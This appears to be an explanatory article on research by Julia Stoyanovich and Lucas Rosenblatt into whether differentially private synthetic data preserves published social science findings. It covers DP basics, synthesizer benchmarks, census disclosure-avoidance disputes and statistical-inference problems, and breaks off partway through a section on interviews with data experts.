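# Julia Stoyanovich and Lucas Rosenblatt on Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data

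## Differential privacy, synthetic data and the problem of measuring usefulness

Hospitals, schools and statistical agencies hold records that would be valuable to researchers but that they cannot lawfully publish. One proposed solution is synthetic data. An algorithm fits a statistical model to the real records and generates artificial ones, none of which describes an actual person. Artificial records can still reveal information about real people if they follow the originals too closely, so computer scientists often add a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy (DP). DP works by adding random noise, which makes the data less accurate. Julia Stoyanovich and Lucas Rosenblatt study whether the noisy data would mislead researchers who use it.

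Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University. She advised Rosenblatt's doctorate, which he completed in 2026, according to his profile at NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Bill Howe of the University of Washington and Christopher Musco of New York University are frequent co-authors. In *Epistemic Parity*, the group's best-known paper, Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022) reran published social science analyses on private synthetic data and counted how many findings still held. The database journal PVLDB published the paper in 2023.

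### The guarantee

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for privacy under which access to a database should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) recounts the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's proof that any release carrying real information violates this standard for some reader with the right background knowledge. For instance, a study that links smoking to cancer changes what an insurer believes about a smoker who never took part. In 2006 Dwork and others proposed a weaker standard, which requires the published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data.

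Formally, a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets X and X′ and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ R] + δ

Two datasets are neighbours when deleting one record from one of them gives the other. Pr[M(X) ∈ R] is the probability that the algorithm M, run on the dataset X, produces a result in R. The data are fixed, so the randomness comes from the algorithm. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Ignoring δ, one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of about 2.72 when ε = 1, and by at most about 5% when ε = 0.05.

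The last symbol, δ (delta), allows for outcomes that break this bound. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that published each person's record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. If δ were 1/n in a dataset of n people, that algorithm would expose one person on average. Rosenblatt and colleagues treat 1/n as an upper limit and usually set δ far below it.

A single count, such as the number of a hospital's patients who have diabetes, is the easiest thing to publish privately. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number η to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its density is (1/(2b))·e^(−|η|/b), where the scale b is 1/ε. If the true count is 500, the possible outputs cluster around 500, and removing one diabetic patient would move the center to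 499. This shift changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

The average size of the error equals b, so the hospital's count is typically off by 1 at ε = 1 and by 20 at ε = 0.05, whatever the size of the count. An error of 20 is negligible in a count of 50,000 but severe in a count of 50, so privacy noise tends to distort the counts of small groups most.

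Budgets add up when several private results describe the same people, a rule that goes by the name of sequential composition. A hospital that publishes 100 counts about all its patients under a total budget of ε = 1 can give each count only 0.01, and the typical error of each rises from 1 to 100. Parallel composition is the happier case. If the 100 counts cover the patients of 100 different towns, each patient affects only one of them, so every count can use the full ε = 1 and the release as a whole still costs 1. (Some authors let neighbouring datasets differ by an altered record instead of a missing one. An altered record can move a patient between towns, which touches two counts and doubles the cost.)

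Computation on the noisy numbers afterwards is free, as long as nobody goes back to the original records.

### From noisy counts to artificial records

A synthesizer is an algorithm that turns these ingredients into a dataset. Most synthesizers start from marginals, which are tables of counts for one variable or a combination of a few. Each person falls into exactly one cell of a marginal, so the same privacy budget covers all its cells. A second marginal counts the same people again, so the two marginals must split the budget.

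A single marginal that crosses all the variables would be too sparse to be useful, even if it received the whole privacy budget. Adult, an extract of US census data that researchers in this field use constantly, has 32,561 records and 15 variables, which by Rosenblatt and colleagues' count allow about 9 × 10^14 combinations. Nearly every cell of the full table would be empty, and the noise in the empty cells would overwhelm the counts in the others.

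A typical synthesizer chooses a limited set of small marginals and measures them with noise. It then fits a probability model to the noisy tables as closely as possible and samples artificial records from the model. Fitting and sampling rely only on the noisy tables, so they use no privacy budget, and the synthesizer can generate any number of records.

Rosenblatt and colleagues work with six synthesizers, which differ mainly in what they measure and what kind of model they fit:

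- MST joins the variables into a tree along the strongest pairwise associations and measures one-way, two-way and a few three-way marginals.
- AIM uses the same modelling engine as MST but picks its marginals in rounds, guided by a list of queries fixed in advance and by where the current model does badly.
- PrivMRF, again with that engine, selects low-dimensional marginals under rules that keep the model small enough to compute.
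- PrivBayes fits a Bayesian network, in which a few other variables predict each variable, and becomes slow when there are many.
- GEM trains a neural network by repeatedly selecting queries, measuring them with noise and updating the network to match.
- PATECTGAN sets two neural networks against each other, one generating records and the other learning, under privacy constraints, to tell them from real ones.

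The synthesizers' privacy guarantees take different forms. PrivBayes satisfies the definition with δ = 0, while MST, PrivMRF and PATECTGAN satisfy it with a small positive δ. AIM and GEM satisfy a variant called zero-concentrated DP, which has its own parameter. Rosenblatt and colleagues use known formulas to convert all of these guarantees to a common ε. They concede that comparing mechanisms across definitions is theoretically difficult, though it has become normal practice for synthesizers.

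### Why no private dataset can serve every use

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published a result in 2003 showing that synthetic data cannot fully replace the original data. This limits its appeal, which is that it looks like a drop-in replacement even for analyses nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose an agency holds one secret yes-or-no attribute for each of n people and answers questions of the form "how many people in this subset have the attribute?" with some error. An attacker asks about many random subsets, then looks for a list of n yeses and noes that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about a large share of the people will, for some of those subsets, give a count that differs from the true one by something on the order of √n. If the agency's errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can rule out that list, and any list that remains must be right about nearly everyone. For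 10,000 people, √n is 100, so if the errors are well below 100, the attacker can recover almost the whole secret column with only modestly more than n questions.

The same argument applies to an artificial dataset. If it gave accurate counts for all these subsets, it would reveal as much as the agency's replies, so a private one has to be wrong about many things, though its designer can influence which. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe this choice as allocating a privacy budget. Spreading the budget evenly over the individual variables yields faithful averages but unreliable relationships between variables, while allocating it to the relationships makes the individual variables less accurate. For example, a model built from an age-by-income table and an income-by-education table will reproduce a link between age and education only as far as income accounts for it. Someone studying income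 may never notice, but someone studying schooling across generations could be badly misled without warning, since current synthesizers tend not to come with a formal description of the error they introduce.

### Proxy tasks

Designers therefore have to guess which uses matter, and they usually test their synthetic data on a proxy task, a standard exercise that stands in for the real use. One common exercise is to train a classifier on a synthetic version of the Adult dataset, have it predict which real people earn more than $50,000 a year, and report its accuracy. Others compare averages, the distributions of one or two variables, or the answers to a batch of random queries. One extensive earlier evaluation that Rosenblatt and colleagues discuss ran range queries in one and two dimensions over 27 public datasets.

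They object that such tasks resemble real work only in procedure. A sociologist also computes averages and fits models, but does so to support a particular claim, which may depend on three variables at once in a small group. Researchers have rarely checked whether a good score on the Adult dataset predicts that such a claim will still hold in the synthetic data. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the choice of six synthesizers in their own paper, which they made partly because earlier comparisons on randomized queries had ranked those synthesizers best.

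The lack of good measures of usefulness also has consequences for privacy. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, a review that grew out of a workshop of academic, industry and public-sector specialists, report that many large deployments settled on budgets that give little if any meaningful protection. Keeping the results useful under a strict budget was too hard. The review asks for utility metrics that let everyone with a stake see the trade-off, and for benchmark experiments. (Rachel Cummings has also worked with Rosenblatt, so the agreement is not wholly independent.)

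### The 2020 census and the loss of trust

The 2020 US census is Rosenblatt and colleagues' main example of what happens without convincing evidence. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected its detailed tables by swapping the records of similar households in nearby places. Then internal tests showed that linking the 2010 census to commercial datasets could reidentify more than 52 million people, as Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) recounts. Federal law makes it a crime to publish census data from which a person can be identified. The Bureau concluded that faster computers and easily available voter and commercial files had made swapping inadequate, and it adopted DP.

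Many researchers objected that the noise distorted demographic totals and worsened the underrepresentation of minorities. Census counts of minority populations help determine federal grants for programmes such as Medicaid and Head Start. Early tests on redistricting data also alarmed the people who would have to use the data. Alabama sued in March 2021, with 16 other states in support. A court refused to block the data's release, Alabama dropped the case, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data. The state totals used to allocate seats in Congress never contained any noise, so the objection is strongest for small places and small groups.

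The Bureau tried persuasion through workshops, technical reports and demonstration datasets, with limited success. Rosenblatt and colleagues say this was partly because outsiders could not compare the noisy tables with the confidential originals. This is one reason their own tests use public data, so that anyone can repeat the comparison.

The dispute now extends well beyond the 2020 method. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, banned "noise infusion" in everything the two agencies publish. They must protect confidentiality by coarsening (publishing less detail) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. It does not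 apply to products already published, and outside researchers who work with confidential files in the federal data centres may still use other methods in their own reports.

A spokesperson quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) said that indiscriminate use of noise had cast doubt on the integrity of the department's statistics, but did not answer a request for examples. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork and other scientists call the order political. They also object on technical grounds that coarsening can destroy detail and still fail to protect privacy. In their example, a town has one brewery and one bottling company, and the agency merges them into a single total for beer-related jobs. If the brewery is a public company with a known headcount, anyone can reconstruct the bottler's headcount by subtraction, because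 the total is exact.

The order delayed the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of households. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), Bureau leaders said at a statistics conference on 2 August that they were not discontinuing any data products. The Census State Data Centers (2026) reported on 29 October that the first estimates under the new policy had come out that day. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027. The Bureau had planned to use DP again in the 2030 census, for which it intends to release demonstration data in mid-2027.

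A lawsuit against the 2020 results is also on appeal at the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* page, after courts dismissed it in February and July 2026. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* addresses whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge a different technique, imputation, and whether they sued in time.

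The ban applies only to the two agencies. Other organizations also want private synthetic data, including ICPSR, the social science archive whose studies Rosenblatt and colleagues used for their tests. ICPSR signed a September letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protesting the survey's delay. Rosenblatt and colleagues report growing interest among ICPSR's leadership and members in keeping sensitive studies closed while releasing synthetic extracts, so that other researchers can still check published results.

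## Epistemic parity: whether published findings survive on private data

Rosenblatt and colleagues computed their measure, epistemic parity, for eight papers that rely on ICPSR studies. A score of 100% means that every tested claim in a paper would have come out the same way if the analysis had used only the synthetic data.

In the formal definition, a finding is a function f that takes a dataset and returns 1 if a claim is true of it and 0 if the claim is false. A synthesizer S takes the real dataset d and a random seed i, and returns an artificial dataset S(i, d). The epistemic parity of S for the finding f is the share of seeds for which

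f(S(i, d)) = f(d)

If a finding holds in the real data and in nine out of ten synthetic datasets, its parity is 90%. A paper's score is the average parity of its findings. Parity measures agreement with the real dataset, not with the world, so a finding that holds in the survey sample only by chance still counts as preserved if it also holds in the synthetic data.

### Turning a paper into true-or-false tests

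Most of the work is writing the functions. At least two researchers read each paper and pick out its main claims, which are usually in the results section. They record the variables and methods behind each claim, write their own code for the analysis and run it on the real data. If they get the published result, or something close enough to support the claim, they code the claim as a test. They then generate the synthetic datasets, run the same code on each one and compare the results.

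The researchers had to interpret some claims before testing them. When a paper reported a "strong" correlation, they followed the common convention that strong means above 0.7. One of the eight papers states that obesity was not associated with later death from cerebrovascular disease (strokes and related conditions), and they tested this by checking whether the correlation was within 0.05 of zero. They also redrew some charts from synthetic data and compared them with the originals by eye.

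How strict a test is depends on how they code it. Most of the claims compare two numbers, and the general rule is that such a claim survives if the numbers stay in the same order. Other tests ask whether a statistic τ comes out close to its real value:

|τ(synthetic) − τ(real)| ≤ α

The tolerance α varies with the claim. The paper's example is 0.01, or one percentage point, for a comparison of two nearly equal proportions.

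These two kinds of test can give different results on the same data. Saw, Chang and Chan (2018) found that 45.1% of American students from the most advantaged families kept an early interest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics careers through to eleventh grade, against 31.9% and 29.9% in the two lower socioeconomic groups. Suppose a synthetic dataset gives 40.1% for the top group and 36.9% for the next one. Both figures are wrong by five points, and the gap has shrunk from 13.2 points to 3.2. The dataset passes a test of order because the most advantaged students are still ahead, but it fails a test with a tolerance of one point. The change in the gap would matter to anyone deciding whether to fund a programme for poorer students.

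The group published its code as SynRD, an open-source Python package. According to DataResponsibly's *SynRD Package*, the documentation in the group's code repository, each test produces both "soft" and "hard" findings. A soft finding is a yes-or-no answer, such as whether more students were interested in science careers in ninth grade than in eleventh. The hard findings are the numbers behind that answer, in this case the size of the drop. The published scores are based on the yes-or-no answers. Other researchers can add papers and synthesizers to SynRD, although the documentation still describes it as a beta version under heavy development.

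### The eight papers

Rosenblatt and colleagues began with four large US studies, each used in at least 100 publications. From those publications they chose recent peer-reviewed papers of at most 30 pages that used only public data. They tried to reproduce 14 papers and succeeded, at least partly, with eight. They spent at least thirty hours on each, and only one was easy. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health was the worst source. Its managers had released several versions of each year's data without recording what had changed, and three of the four attempts to reproduce papers based on it failed.

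Three of the eight papers, including Saw and colleagues', use a study that followed ninth-graders starting in 2009. Lee and Simpkins (2021) examine students whose mathematics teachers give them little support, and Jeong and colleagues (2021) examine racial bias in software that predicts mathematics scores. Two papers use Add Health, a study of adolescents that began in 1994. Fruiht and Chan (2018) examine mentors of first-generation college students, and Iverson and Terry (2021) ask whether men who played high school football are more prone to depression later. Fairman and colleagues (2019) use the drug survey to study young people who try marijuana before alcohol or cigarettes. The last two papers use Americans' Changing Lives, a long-running survey of adults. Assari and Bazargan (2019) study obesity and cerebrovascular death, and Pierce and Quiroz (2019) study how family and friends affect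 people's emotions.

Together the papers supplied 106 findings, according to the published table of finding types. Fifty compare averages between groups or over time, and the rest include 13 correlations and various regression results. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may favour simple claims, because a claim with clearly described calculations is easier to reproduce.

The synthetic data covered only the variables each paper used. Jeong and colleagues, for example, used 57 of the more than 7,000 variables in the high school study, so the synthesizers received only those 57. This is much easier than synthesizing a full study, and an archive could do the same only if it knew in advance which variables a researcher wanted.

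The researchers ran the six synthesizers at their recommended settings with six privacy budgets, from ε = e^−3 (about 0.05) to ε = e^2 (about 7.4). They fitted each synthesizer ten times per budget with different random seeds, then drew 25 datasets from each fitted model, each with as many records as the original. Privacy noise enters only during fitting, so most of the variation is between the ten fits rather than the 25 draws. Fitting is slow, and ten fits are too few to measure that variation well. Rosenblatt and colleagues concede in their teaching slides that they underreport it.

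(The published text mentions five synthesizers in some places and six in others. The slides describe an earlier design with five synthesizers and four budgets, which probably explains the discrepancy. The results cover six.)

A finding might also be too fragile to hold up even without privacy noise. As a control, the researchers ran a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the real records random weights, so some respondents count more than others, and reruns the analysis. This imitates the variation that would come from surveying a slightly different set of people. Over 97% of the findings held in every repetition. Three did not, and Rosenblatt and colleagues say it would be unfair to hold a synthesizer to a higher standard on those.

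### Results by paper

| Paper | Records | Variables | Possible combinations of values | Epistemic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Simpkins | 14,575 | 9 | 5 × 10^17 | 100% with all six synthesizers |
| Fruiht and Chan | 4,173 | 11 | 220,000 | 100% with all six |
| Pierce and Quiroz | 1,585 | 17 | 7 × 10^11 | 100% with five; PrivMRF could not run |
| Saw and colleagues | 20,242 | 9 | 43,000 | Very high, apart from one finding |
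| Assari and Bazargan | 3,361 | 16 | 9 × 10^9 | Very high, apart from one finding |
| Fairman and colleagues | 293,581 | 6 | 203,000 | Reasonable only with PrivBayes and MST |
| Iverson and Terry | 1,762 | 27 | 6 × 10^15 | Convincing only with GEM |
| Jeong and colleagues | 15,054 | 57 | 7 × 10^42 | 100% with GEM and PATECTGAN; the others could not run |

Rosenblatt and colleagues call the overall performance impressive, and for the first five papers it was. They attribute the success to relatively simple data and warn that many variables, or variables with many possible values, remain a problem. But the number of possible combinations cannot fully explain the results. Every synthesizer scored 100% on Lee and Simpkins' data, even though those data allow more combinations than Iverson and Terry's.

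The two datasets differ most in how closely their variables are related. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one variable from knowing another, and is zero when they are unrelated. Averaged over pairs of variables, it is 2.862 in Lee and Simpkins' data, the highest of the eight, and 0.004 in Iverson and Terry's, the lowest. Several synthesizers use mutual information to decide which marginals to measure. When all the relationships are weak, it is hard to tell useful marginals from useless ones, and Iverson and Terry's 27 variables give 351 pairs to choose from. Only GEM did well on their data, and theirs was the only paper of the eight on which it was the best synthesizer.

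The trouble with Fairman and colleagues' paper is harder to explain. Its data has the fewest variables and by far the most records, which should help, because the noise in a count does not grow with the count. Rosenblatt and colleagues say that a large sample with few possible values made the data very sensitive to noise in the marginals. This explanation is not convincing, because PrivBayes and MST did well on this paper while AIM, GEM and PATECTGAN did badly under the same range of budgets. That suggests the way a synthesizer models the data mattered at least as much.

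Computing time was the main obstacle with Jeong and colleagues' 57 variables. The researchers gave each synthesizer six hours to fit a dataset, and only the two based on neural networks, PATECTGAN and GEM, finished. The text of the published paper reports 100% for both, although a caption credits PATECTGAN alone. The perfect scores are a little puzzling because the paper's summary describes both synthesizers as far from reasonable utility on complex data. Either the synthesizers are better than the summary suggests, or Jeong and colleagues' findings are easy to preserve.

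No synthesizer did best in every case. PrivMRF was so slow, even with a graphics processor, that the researchers report its results only for ε = 1. PrivBayes, published in 2017 and the oldest of the marginal-based and Bayesian methods, often beat MST. The researchers suggest this is because many findings concern conditional relationships, such as the rate of drug use within a given group, which PrivBayes models directly and MST does not. MST's designers also had larger datasets in mind.

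The results partly weaken Rosenblatt and colleagues' criticism of proxy tasks. The researchers were surprised by how many findings involve only one or two variables, even in the papers where the synthesizers performed poorly. Older evaluations tested such simple quantities, and the researchers now allow that those evaluations may be suitable proxies. This conclusion calls for some caution because their selection may have favoured simple claims.

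### Three findings that every synthesizer failed

Three findings failed with every synthesizer at every budget. One is Assari and Bazargan's statement that people in their sample had 12.53 years of schooling on average. Another is a list from Iverson and Terry of five pairs of percentages, giving the shares of men with particular diagnoses. The third is Saw and colleagues' comparison of socioeconomic groups, the source of the 45.1% and 31.9% above. (The published paper numbers it 96 in one sentence and 94 in another.)

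Rosenblatt and colleagues say the synthetic figures fell outside the tolerance because these claims give specific measurements of variables with many possible values, which need more noise. This may be right for years of schooling, but it fits Saw and colleagues' data less well, because they have the fewest possible combinations of values of all eight datasets.

The strictness of the tests probably matters more. Two of the three claims give exact figures and make no comparison. The original 95% confidence interval for the schooling average starts at 12.34, about 0.2 years below the estimate, so a very tight tolerance would require more precision than the survey has. Saw and colleagues' claim makes several comparisons. The same sentence reports that 9.0% of the most advantaged students developed a new interest in science careers by eleventh grade, against 6.1% and 5.4% in the two lower groups.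 An error of five percentage points would leave the larger gap in the right direction but could easily reverse these smaller ones.

### Why the privacy budget hardly mattered

Parity barely changed when ε rose from 0.05 to 7.4, even though that increase enormously weakens the privacy guarantee and cuts the noise in a simple count by a factor of almost 150. AIM and MST improved a little with larger budgets, PrivBayes did best at ε = e (about 2.7), and GEM and PATECTGAN showed no clear response. The easy findings mostly survived at the smallest budget, although some began to fail there, and the difficult ones still failed at the largest.

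Rosenblatt and colleagues conjecture that the structure of a synthesizer's model matters more than the amount of noise. If the model leaves out the relationship that a claim depends on, measuring everything else more accurately will not recover it. The split between synthesizers on Fairman and colleagues' data supports this. If the conjecture is right, an agency could choose a strict privacy budget without making the data much less useful, and put its effort into finding a suitable synthesizer.

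A less welcome possibility is that yes-or-no tests are too coarse to detect the noise. Suppose two groups of 5,000 people have rates of 45% and 32%, and the synthesizer splits its budget evenly over 20 marginals. The typical error in a count is about 3 people at ε = 7.4 and 20 people at ε = 1, which changes a rate by 0.4 points. Both errors are too small to reverse the order of the groups, so a test of order gives the same answer even though one dataset is seven times noisier. At ε = 0.05, the typical error is 400 people, or 8 points, and the order will sometimes flip. The published results show roughly this pattern, staying almost flat except for some damage at the lowest budgets.

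Both explanations may be partly true. Coarse tests can explain why some easy findings survive heavy noise, and missing structure can explain why some difficult ones fail under light noise. Running the synthesizers without noise would help separate the two, since any remaining failure would have to come from the model. The benchmark stops at ε = 7.4, where the synthesizers still add noise. SynRD's hard findings could also help, because they show how far the numbers moved even when the answer stayed the same.

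A yes-or-no test of whether a finding holds on synthetic data can miss a large change in the size of the effect, as a later study shows. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) used AIM to synthesize data from about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont who wore sleep-tracking rings, then repeated a published regression on the synthetic data. In the real data, each hour a student slept beyond their own average was associated with a stress score 0.897 points lower. At ε = 1, the synthetic data gave the wrong sign, with stress 0.130 points higher. At ε = 2, the estimate was −0.028, which would pass a test of direction even though the effect had almost vanished. At ε = 5, the value they recommend, the estimate was −0.316, about a third of the size in the real data.

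The budget clearly affected the results. A second model, which predicted stress from survey answers, explained 71% of the variation in the real data, 39% at ε = 1 and 68% at ε = 5. The sleep estimates, however, did not improve steadily as the budget grew. They were −0.214 at ε = 10 and −0.944 at ε = 20. The comparison uses only one synthetic dataset per budget, so some of these jumps may be due to chance. Rosenblatt and colleagues use repeated seeds to address this problem.

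### Evidence since 2023

The benchmark results cover synthesizers available in 2023, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eight papers with newer synthesizers. Rosenblatt and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in the journal SIGMOD Record in March 2024, with the same six synthesizers and the same results.

Another comparison suggests that computing time is still an obstacle. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, tested recent methods in a common framework so that differences in data preparation would not distort the ranking. Some statistical methods produced the most useful data but ran more slowly than most of those based on machine learning. The ranking does not show which published claims would survive, but the trade-off resembles the one in the 2023 benchmark, where the marginal-based methods did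 well on small problems but could not finish the largest.

Epidemiologists have applied the same kind of test to synthetic data made without DP. *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (2025) used adversarial random forests, a method built from decision trees, to generate synthetic versions of data from sources including the German National Cohort and Canada's Guelph Family Health Study, then repeated published analyses on them. The results agreed with the original findings in every study, even where there were few records relative to the number of variables. Using fewer and simpler variables improved the synthetic data further. The datasets and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2023 benchmark, but the study makes it less likely that synthesis alone explains the failures on a dataset like Iverson and Terry's. The privacy guarantee is a more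 plausible cause, because it limits how many relationships a synthesizer can measure accurately.

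## What a high score proves and what data users ask for

When a paper scores 100%, its published claims would have survived a switch to synthetic data. The score does not show that a researcher with a new question could safely use the same data. Rosenblatt and colleagues claim only that scientists can use private synthetic data "in certain contexts", by which they mean fairly simple tables with few variables. Even that claim needs some defence, because several kinds of bad data can earn a high score.

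### False discoveries

Epistemic parity only tests published claims. A synthesizer could preserve all of them, introduce twenty false relationships, and still score 100%. Rosenblatt and colleagues admit this and compare it to the file-drawer problem, in which studies without positive results go unpublished. They expect the problem to be worse in datasets with many variables, which offer more hypotheses to test. For future work, they suggest simulating data with both real and spurious relationships.

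Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?* They drew two groups from the same distribution, so any difference between them was due to chance, and passed the records to five synthesizers. Then they ran a standard test for group differences on the synthetic data, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. At the usual 5% significance level, a valid test would report a difference in about 50 of the 1,000 runs.

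Four of the five synthesizers produced far more false positives than that under at least some budgets. A histogram with Laplace noise and Private-PGM (the modelling engine inside MST, AIM and PrivMRF) both produced too many when ε was below 5, although with 20,000 original records they avoided this problem down to ε = 1. MWEM, an older method that resembles AIM, produced too many even at ε = 10. The fourth synthesizer, which trains two neural networks against each other, produced more false positives as the privacy guarantee became weaker.

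This happens with the noisy histogram because it adds a separate random number to every cell of each group's table. With 500 people spread over 200 cells, the average cell holds 2.5 people, while the typical noise at ε = 0.1 is about 20. The noise gives the two groups' distributions different shapes, and the significance test allows only for ordinary sampling error. In one example, a p-value of 0.90 in the original data became 0.00002 in the synthetic data.

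Only one method, a smoothed histogram, kept false positives at the proper level under every privacy budget. It adds the same amount to every cell before sampling, which makes the two groups' distributions flatter and more alike. This also hides real differences, so the method was useful only with a large original dataset and a budget of at least 5.

In simulated prostate cancer records, Montoya Perez and colleagues often detected real group differences more frequently in the synthetic data than in the originals, because the artificial differences were so strong. A finding can therefore be reproduced in data that would also support many false ones, so a high parity score doesn't rule out false positives. Since parity hardly depends on ε, an agency that relied on the scores alone might choose a strict privacy budget, where most of these synthesizers produced the most false positives.

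### Margins of error

A test of order ignores the size of an effect and its statistical significance. Rosenblatt and colleagues accepted this for the sake of simplicity and generality. They considered a more demanding method, Rubin's combining rules, which statisticians developed for missing data and later adapted to synthetic data. An agency releases m synthetic datasets, and an analyst runs the same analysis on each. The combined estimate is the average of the m results, and its variance is

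T = (1 + 1/m)·b − v̂

Here b is the variance among the m estimates, and v̂ is the average of the variances the analyst calculates within each dataset. Subtracting v̂ removes the variation that comes from drawing each dataset at random. The analyst can then build a confidence interval from T.

Rosenblatt and colleagues declined to use the rules because the rules depend on the estimates being normally distributed. That assumption may be reasonable for a simple average, but they were uncomfortable making it for regression coefficients from separately trained synthesizers.

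Räisä, Jälkö and colleagues (2022) describe a more basic problem in *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. An ordinary synthesizer measures its marginals once and fits a single model to them. If the noise exaggerates the link between two variables, every dataset drawn from that model will exaggerate it too. The datasets agree with each other, so b is small and the interval is too narrow. Refitting the synthesizer would expose the error, as the benchmark's ten fits do, but each refit on confidential data uses more of the privacy budget. A user usually gets only one release. If a finding has 90% parity, about one release in ten gives the wrong answer, and the user cannot tell whether theirs does.

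Räisä and colleagues instead propose noise-aware inference. The data holder knows how much noise was added to the marginals, and can use this to work out a range of models that could plausibly have produced the noisy tables. Each synthetic dataset is then generated from a different model in that range. The variation between datasets now reflects the noise, so Rubin's rules give sensible intervals. This method doesn't use the original records again, so it causes no further privacy loss.

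They tested the idea on 2,000 simulated records with three yes-or-no variables. PrivBayes and three other ordinary synthesizers gave 95% confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, even at ε = 100, which offers no meaningful privacy. The noise-aware method's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The method also worked on ten variables from the Adult dataset, where its intervals at ε = 1 were not much wider than those from the real data.

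The method handles only discrete variables, and someone must make sure beforehand that the marginals contain the relationships the analyst will need. Its most accurate version took up to ten hours on the Adult dataset, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary synthesizer.

*Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) shows that intervals also have to be wider where the privacy noise is strongest if they are to contain the true value as often as stated. In its experiments, an analysis that treated private synthetic data as real produced narrow intervals that contained the true value only 1.4% to 84.4% of the time. The lowest rate occurred with 500 records and ε = 0.1. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) derives corrected intervals for linear regression because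 the uncorrected ones were also too narrow. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026) applies noise-aware inference to the average effect of a treatment.

Removing the privacy noise would solve only part of the problem. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) found in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* that analysts get unacceptably many false positives when they treat synthetic records as real observations, even if the estimates are right on average.

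Rosenblatt and colleagues agree that statistical models should account for the error that privacy adds, but say their own work does not address this. Parity lets a data holder check whether a claim would come out the same way, but it doesn't help a researcher judge how much to trust a new estimate.

### Agreement by chance

Synthetic data can reproduce some findings by chance. If a finding says that one group's average is higher than another's, pure noise will get the order right half the time. A paper made up of such findings would score about 50% on noise, so a score of 60% would mean very little. A perfect score is much less likely to happen by chance, since noise would get ten independent comparisons right only about once in a thousand attempts. Findings from the same paper are rarely independent, but chance still cannot explain a score of 100% over ten separate fits.

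Missing relationships are a more serious worry. If you shuffle each column of a real dataset separately, every variable keeps its own distribution, but all the correlations disappear. The shuffled data will still reproduce essentially every finding of the form "X is not associated with Y", such as Assari and Bazargan's claim about obesity and cerebrovascular death.

Shuffled data would also pass many comparisons over time. If interest in science careers fell among students as a whole between ninth and eleventh grade, it would tend to fall in every subgroup of the shuffled data. All the synthesizers preserved the seven findings of this type in Saw and colleagues' paper, but that is weak evidence if the subgroups followed the overall trend.

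A shuffled dataset would not score high across the whole benchmark, because 24 of the findings compare groups and another 19 compare regression coefficients. But nobody knows how much of each paper's score it would earn. The benchmark has an upper control, the bootstrap on the real data, but no lower one. Scoring a shuffled dataset alongside the synthesizers would be an easy way to add a lower control.

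### Which findings entered the benchmark

Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge their bias toward easily reproduced claims. It affects which findings they chose within papers as well as which papers they chose. They reproduced 10 of 14 findings in Pierce and Quiroz's paper and 16 of 18 in Assari and Bazargan's. They had to leave out a result of Lee and Simpkins' that came from a complicated statistical package, and the parts of Fruiht and Chan's paper that relied on hand-coded answers about what mentors did. Claims like these may well be harder for synthesizers to reproduce too, so the scores probably overstate how well synthesizers perform.

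Rosenblatt and colleagues synthesize only the variables each paper uses. They justify this by treating the selection as the researcher's statement of what matters, and they allow for any relationship among the selected variables. This fits a researcher who has finished a project, but an economist whom Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich interviewed for *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (2024) said that researchers start by downloading whatever variables seem relevant, and only later find out which ones they need and how to analyse them. Someone who works this way would need either a synthetic version of the whole study or a new synthetic dataset, with a new share of the privacy budget, every time the selection changes.

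### What 17 data experts wanted

The economist was one of 17 interviewees, all based in the United States, from fields including medicine, education, psychology and public policy. The interviews lasted 47 minutes on average. The interviewer asked each person to define three privacy terms and used the answers to roughly score their familiarity with the subject. The interviewer then showed them a made-up medical table and a private synthetic version of it, with charts comparing the two, and asked whether they would use or publish results from such data.

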